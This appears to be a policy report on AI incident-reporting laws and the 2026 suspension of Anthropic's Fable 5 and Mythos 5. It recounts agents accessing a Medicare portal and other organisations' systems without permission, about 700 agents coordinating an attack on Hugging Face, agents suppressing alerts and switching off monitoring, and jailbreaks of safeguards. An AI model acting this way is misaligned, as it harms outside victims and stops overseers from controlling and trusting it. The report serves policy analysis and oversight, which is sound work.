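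An incident proves that a behaviour is possible outside a simulation. It is poor evidence of how often the model misbehaves, since it may be one bad run among millions, and it doesn't show what a later version with better safeguards would do.

### Harm, near misses and hazards

Reporting systems in other industries distinguish between events that caused harm, near misses and hazards. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, that is an event that caused harm. If the agent tries to delete them but lacks permission, that is a near miss, because only one barrier stopped the damage. If an engineer finds that the agent could reach the records but has never tried to, that is a hazard.

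The line between a harmful incident and a near miss is not always clear. The Australian incident was harmful if unauthorised access counts as harm in itself, but closer to a near miss if only damage to people or services counts. UK AISI's July test could have caused harm, but it was a near miss because a volunteer refused to accept malicious code.

Near misses and hazards are usually much more common than serious harm, and a government that hears about them can act before anyone gets hurt. This was part of the purpose of California's law, SB 53. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need these alerts so they can intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. But most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires that harm has already happened. The definition covers four kinds of event:

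- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

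Only the last of these can apply to a near miss. Some summaries make the law sound broader than it is. The law firm ZwillGen's summary, for example, includes behaviour that "materially risks" death or serious injury, but under the statute a loss of control that merely could have killed someone is not enough.

### Definitions and deadlines

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
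|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of event above | Substantially the same events | Serious incidents, with a separate time limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
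| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | "Without undue delay" |
| Starting point | Discovery of the incident | Knowledge of the incident, or a reasonable belief that it happened | Awareness that the model was involved | Not specified |
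| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None of its own; the Act's fines apply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California deadlines come from the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces. All frontier developers in the state must report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. The final version of New York's law kept the 72-hour limit but lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

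When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. A company investigating strange log entries might argue for weeks that it hasn't yet "discovered" an incident. New York makes that argument harder, because developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

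The European Code deals with the same problem by allowing an incomplete first report, so officials get a warning quickly. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. OpenAI gave an agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the agent ran into difficulties, it took unauthorised actions to get the data, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

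The best account of what followed comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in California). OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

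Just under 83 days passed between these events. The government counted 84 because it used the American date for the first and the Australian date for the second. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* repeats the government's figure.

OpenAI says it found the incident in mid-August, while checking old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) gives the date as 11 August. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, Australian time. These may well be the same day in different time zones, so 12 August is a reasonable latest date for the discovery. OpenAI discovered the breach about 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

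OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those 29 days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but did not mention the breach.

The email went to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and were used to receiving hoaxes. They read the email on 11 September, started validating the flaw the following Monday and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September,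 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The email also seems to have been wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, even though OpenAI had spent a month checking the facts. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence of this, but less than three weeks later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Defenders need to know immediately when credentials have been taken, because they may have to replace them before someone else uses them.

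### Would the laws have required a report?

If each deadline had applied to the Medicare incident, with discovery on 12 August, OpenAI would have missed all of them.

| Rule | Time limit | Latest date for the report | Days late on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 14 August | 27 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
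| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | 22 August | 19 |
| SB 53, ordinary deadline; EU Code, other serious harm | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

Even if OpenAI discovered the incident as late as 15 August, the longest deadline would have passed on 30 August.

But the incident probably met none of the American definitions. Nobody died or got hurt, no one stole the model's weights, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that makes a risk catastrophic under SB 53. The law's deception category covers only the developer's own controls, and the agent got around the Australian government's controls. New York's definition would give the same result.

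The European definitions fit the incident a little better. It probably falls outside Article 55, because a statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure and the agent does not seem to have accessed personal information. But it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. OpenAI could reply that the Act itself does not list such breaches, that the portal is outside Europe, and that the model was not on the European market.

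A more basic problem is that none of the four rules in the first table requires a developer to warn an organisation attacked by its model. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, not Services Australia. Many cybersecurity laws leave reporting to the victim, which works only if the victim has noticed the attack.

In November, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a government review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The duty would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It would cover the Medicare incident because the wording does not require anyone to get hurt. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*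 (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty yet and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

### Other breaches during company tests

The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI's technical report dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

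METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. An incident can reveal behavior that a capability test isn't measuring. In this case, OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and learned that its agents would cooperate on a large scale against an outside company.

This attack comes closer to California's definition than the Medicare incident does. If agents deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, the fourth category might apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But breaking through a control is not necessarily deceptive, and the state would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If the attack was reportable, its discovery on 20 July would have made a report due by 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. The clearest example of the fourth category may be OpenAI's October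 report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

Similar incidents at other companies soon became public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, and Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into systems, apparently Meta's own, during an evaluation, Mynavi News reported.

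| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Discovery | Disclosure | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | To Services Australia on 10 September; to the public on 24 September, Australian time | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July for the attack; later in July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
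| Anthropic, three organisations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | By 18 September | 18 September | Google |
| Meta, apparently its own systems | During an evaluation, by September | By September | By late September | Meta |

Some of the dates are only upper limits, because a company may have known about an incident long before it told the public. It may also have warned the victims privately. In Google's case, at least 110 days passed between the incident and its public confirmation, which is longer than the delay that angered the Australian government.

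Hugging Face, an AI company, is the only victim in the table known to have raised the alarm before the developer did. A government would therefore miss many of these incidents if it waited for victims to report them, so it has to rely on developers' records.

### Why incidents go unreported

A developer may not notice an incident. According to the Australian documents, OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If an automated filter wrongly flagged just one harmless run in 100,000, a review of one billion runs would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to examine them to find the few real incidents. Live monitoring has the same problem, but engineers can stop a run while it is happening.

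Reporting deadlines that start at discovery do not shorten the delay before discovery. Even with a duty to report within an hour of discovery, Australia would not have been warned until 12 August, 54 days after the breach. Such deadlines may also discourage companies from reviewing old records, because companies only have to report what they find. A law could require regular reviews of the runs in which a model had internet access, or count the deadline from when a competent developer should have noticed the incident.

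If a report can become evidence against the company that files it, the company also has a legal reason to interpret the definition narrowly and write as little as possible. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general used the company's admission about losing control of agents, and other developers' lawyers have probably noticed.

The Australian recommendations include considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and considering protection for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. The protection would be modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which generally prevent the government from taking regulatory action against a company using information the company voluntarily gave the government's cyber agencies. A regulator can still obtain the same facts in other ways.

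These two ideas are compatible if the law punishes careless testing and rewards early reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* predicts that companies that report on time will receive some protection from penalties. It also says the Australian Federal Police had not investigated OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage, because they get bad publicity while their competitors stay silent. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*.

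OpenAI also has its own reporting scheme, which it published on 16 September with six examples of misbehaviour. The Medicare incident was not among them, although OpenAI had told Services Australia about it six days earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", and that OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of these as soon as possible. It is reasonable to delay publication while the victim repairs its systems, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

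### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. NASA has no power to punish pilots and does not regulate airlines.

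A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter to clarify details. They remove names and other identifying details, return the identification slip to the reporter as proof of filing, and add the report to a public database. If they see an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

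Filing a report also protects people from some penalties. If the FAA later finds out about the mistake in another way, it can record a violation but will normally not fine the person or suspend their licence. This applies only if the mistake was accidental, the person had not committed another violation in the previous five years, and they filed the report within ten days of the event or of when they became aware, or should have become aware, of it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines and pilots must report accidents separately to the accident investigators.

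Aviation therefore has a strict duty to report serious harm and a confidential route for reporting less serious incidents. State AI laws also require reports of serious harm, though with a very high threshold, but they provide no confidential route for lesser incidents. Under a similar ten-day rule, OpenAI would have had until 22 August to report the Medicare incident and earn protection, and its email would have been 19 days late.

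Sharing near misses could have helped in 2026, when models from three companies broke into outside systems in April, in May, and in June or July. If Anthropic or Google had noticed its first incident at the time and reported it, a central office could have told every developer to check tests with internet access before OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal. A reporting system would not have helped if neither company knew about its incident until later.

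Some parts of the aviation system would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone who read about 700 agents attacking a software company would soon guess whose they were. In aviation the protection goes to individuals, but in AI it would mostly go to companies, which might use it to avoid the consequences of careless decisions. The protection should therefore probably exclude known hazards that a company had failed to fix.

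NASA's database can't show how often any kind of mistake happens, because people choose what to report. AI incident reports would have the same limitation. An increase in reports might mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest, so governments would be wrong to rank developers by the number of incidents they report.

### Reports that officials can use

An agency needs enough detail to recognise that two reports describe the same problem. New York's law requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster. California requires the same four items. A report on the Medicare incident could meet these requirements in half a page without telling officials which model was involved, what permissions it had or why monitoring had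 missed it.

The European Code requires much more, including the chain of events, the cause as far as the developer knows it, what the developer has done in response, and patterns in near misses that may be connected to the incident. An analyst would need these details to compare incidents at different companies.

California's reports go to an emergency management agency that has little experience with AI, and New York's go to DIGIT, which is still tiny. The public can also file reports in both states, so officials will have to separate real incidents from hoaxes and complaints about chatbots. Officials in either state would probably learn more from ten good reports than from 10,000 unsorted alerts sent by a single developer.

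A single technical body, such as CAISI or UK AISI, could sensibly analyse the reports that regulators receive. Its role would be closer to NASA's than a regulator's is. However, UK AISI depends on developers for access to models, and CAISI's independence from the White House is in doubt. New York's law could avoid some duplication because, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the state office can accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard, but no such federal rule exists yet.

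Governments also need better procedures for receiving reports. Services Australia took about 36 hours to open an email about an intrusion into its server. A staffed contact point that every developer knew about would have fixed this at little cost. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Australia's national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require a proper method of notification.

### Official inquiries

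When reports are late or incomplete, officials can open an inquiry. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month over the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC and Senate committees can both get information that a short incident report leaves out. The FTC can legally demand documents and written answers, and a Senate committee can issue subpoenas and question executives in public. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might ask whether a company's promises about security were true. A senator may want material for a new law, or publicity. Neither kind of inquiry is designed to show network defenders what to fix.

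Australia's parliament has so far produced the more useful public evidence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The emails came out the following month because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. They showed delays by both the government and OpenAI, which a report written by either might have left out. But they came out more than five months after the breach, too late to help contain it.

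### A channel between Washington and Beijing

An escaped agent can also cause an international crisis, because its target may not be able to tell it apart from a foreign government's hackers. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios and Reuters.

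A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union provides a precedent. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. The agreement therefore covered near misses and false alarms as well as disasters.

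An AI channel could work similarly. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's network, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and share what the ministry needed to remove the agent. Beijing would have reason to doubt the explanation, since a government could blame a rogue agent for a deliberate attack. Technical records from the developer would make the explanation more believable, but they might also reveal what the model can do.

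The US government also can't explain an incident to another government if it doesn't know about it. If the agent that opened the Medicare files in June had instead entered a Chinese government system, and OpenAI had followed the same reporting timetable, Chinese investigators could have had almost 12 weeks to decide for themselves who had attacked them.

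## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. This was the first time it had given an AI company such an order, and it did not publish its reasons.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including filters that pass risky requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

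At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The order also affected the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

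OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time, and the government soon limited that model too.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | OpenAI is already showing the model to officials |
| 12 June | Commerce Department sends its letter; Anthropic shuts off both models | |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials | |
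| 24 June | | OpenAI's chief executive discusses the release with Lutnick |
| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions may use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI releases the model to about 20 partners |
| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the model to the public |

### What officials knew, and from whom

The government had evidence about Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Transformer, CAISI also seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown.

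The new evidence came from other companies. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and five more companies found a way around them, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies the company with computing power.

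It is unclear how much the government's own tests contributed to the decision. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. At a House hearing in July, he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

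Transformer instead describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied technical facts and others decided what they meant. CAISI's report might have shown whether they are, but the centre was no longer publishing its assessments.

### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

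A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". The official told Fox Business that the company had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously, even though the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and the company had refused.

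Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call either, and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Gizmodo instead reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with the letter, so it is unclear whether the company had any real chance to respond before the order.

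The two sides also disagree about how serious the weakness was. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company got the same results when it gave the same tasks to weaker models already on the market. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report unpaid, at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the model was "working as intended", according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

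Anthropic's account of the weakness has better public support, since it named the models it compared and let an outside expert read the report. But all of this evidence came through Anthropic. Anthropic believed that officials had received only one finding, but Fox Business mentions six companies, so it may have been wrong.

The government also has a good argument that does not depend on how much harm Amazon's researchers could do. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered Mythos without safeguards too dangerous for the public. If users could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the company had in effect released the model it had promised to hold back. On this view, officials needed evidence only that the safeguards were weak, because Anthropic had already conceded the danger. But the argument requires that the safeguards were easy to get past, and testers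 found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, which suggests that getting full access was difficult.

### Export-control law on a released model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has regularly sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

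The letter cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use by certain countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice, since the order also applied to people from every other country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

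A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

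The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, so access might eventually give away the technology. It could also argue that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, but he wrote the day before the text of the letter became public. The Harvard essay, which examines the text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the courts may never rule on the government's authority.

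BIS normally consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy about export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not require their formal approval. The process was therefore fast, but nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check the evidence or legal reasoning behind the order. EU law, by contrast, normally lets the developer respond first.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, because they limit who can use a model, but any user, including an American criminal, can exploit a weakness in its safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied with the letter and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the weakness.

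### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and attached a list of those partners. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he kept the right to change the list at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

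The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was more worried about who used the models than about what they could do. The letter mentions "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people who should not have it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were also concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Better filters on Fable 5 would not have addressed that concern.

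On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. None of the commitments includes a measurable standard, such as the share of attacks the safeguards must stop.

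The main technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

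### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch. It expected to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request and does not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

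CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

That is legally correct, since OpenAI had received no export-control order. But Tom's Hardware reports that, according to sources, Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Altman had also just seen Anthropic lose its two best models within hours. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A company in OpenAI's position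 would reasonably have treated the request as an instruction.

The government restricted Fable 5 after a report of a specific weakness, but it has not published any finding against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 below the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Yet on 26 June both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their strongest models only to customers that the government had approved.

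OpenAI got the milder treatment, perhaps because it consulted officials early and agreed to wait. But Anthropic had also let the government test its models before release. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and some observers suspected that the order was a punishment. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, and there are no published criteria to compare them against.

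### Evidence without agreed criteria

Four House members, from both parties, asked Lutnick for those criteria on 18 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), contains 12 questions, including whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested all of them against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

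Anthropic's answer was to start drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 weakness would score very low on the first measure, because older models could do the same things. On the administration's account, it would score high on the first two measures. The measures would have shown what to test, though they would not have ended the disagreement. CAISI could have given the same tasks to Fable 5 and to several models already on sale, then published the difference in results without revealing the technique.

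The draft still does not set the score at which a government should step in. Companies should not choose that score, because they have an interest in setting it high. The draft also does not cover concerns about who the customers are, which seem to have been part of the Mythos 5 decision.

Officials need some discretion because they may have to act on a serious warning before the evidence is complete. But a rule could allow a restriction of a few days, provided that the government gives the developer its evidence and has another agency review the order before extending it.

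### The case that improvised action worked

Supporters of the administration can argue that it got results by July that it would not have had if it had waited for agreed criteria. Within 18 days Anthropic had a new filter and had promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its testers, and computing power for its research. OpenAI accepted a delay without a formal order. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

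The cooperation is probably the most valuable of these results, since CAISI otherwise depends entirely on companies' goodwill. The evidence that the order made Fable 5 safer is weaker. The filter stops one reported technique, and if older models could do the same things, blocking it in Fable 5 barely slows an attacker. Anthropic might also have built the filter without an order, as OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent without one. The order was necessary only if Anthropic had refused to act, and the two sides disagree about whether it did.

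The shutdown also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. They lost access for at least two weeks, and foreign partners had to wait longer. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. The episode could also make companies more reluctant to share evidence. After Amazon reported a weakness, the product of a company it had invested in became unavailable worldwide, so the next company to find a weakness may prefer to tell only the developer.

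## What governments and developers publish and withhold

Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were based on a government evaluation of the risks, but the government has not published that evaluation. Full government test reports on American models rarely become public. Several people handle a result before it is published, and each can remove information.

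### From a full test report to a published sentence

Suppose a government tester finds a prompt that gets an unreleased model to give dangerous advice about a pathogen in six of ten attempts. The tester's full report contains the prompt, the ten answers, the model version, and an expert's opinion on how much the advice would help a weapons maker.

The institute that ran the test is the first to remove material from any public version. It withholds the prompt and the answers because someone could copy them, and it may withhold its methods so that developers can't train a model to pass. If the test drew on secret intelligence, a security agency can classify that part, which prevents the institute from publishing it.

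The developer receives more detail than the public because it needs the prompt to repair the model. It then decides how much to say about the test in its system card. It might write that outside testers found a weakness and that it has fixed the problem. Readers would not learn that the prompt worked six times out of ten, or whether anyone repeated the test after the repair.

Legislators decide which documents a developer must publish and which of the government's copies people can request. They can also force the release of documents, as Australia's Senate did with the emails about the Medicare breach.

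| Who | What they may remove | Whether they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Prompts, dangerous answers, methods, company secrets | No general duty |
| Security agency | Anything it can lawfully classify | Usually only if someone sues for the record, and then in outline |
| Developer | Anything that no law requires it to publish; some details of documents that it must publish | For required documents in California and New York, as far as it safely can |
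| Legislature | Whole categories of filings from public-records requests | The exemption is in the statute, for anyone to read |

### Disclosure rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 makes two documents public, the safety framework and the transparency report. A developer may redact them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so withholding a bad result carries less legal risk than denying it.

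A developer could arguably meet the transparency report's requirement on outside evaluators by naming a government institute as a tester without saying what the institute found.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't obtain them through records requests. The exemption covers whole documents, so officials do not have to release redacted versions. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) and the attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

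The public will get a yearly summary instead of the incident reports. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce this summary for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the state has only a handful of frontier developers, OES may struggle to describe an incident usefully without identifying the company.

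The first report could also be very short. The Medicare breach probably fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and the attack on Hugging Face may have too. A report with no incidents would not show that 2026 was a safe year.

New York allows redactions on nearly the same grounds. Its new office, DIGIT, will also issue annual reports. The state's general public-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets that would help a company's competitors and information that could endanger lives or computer security.

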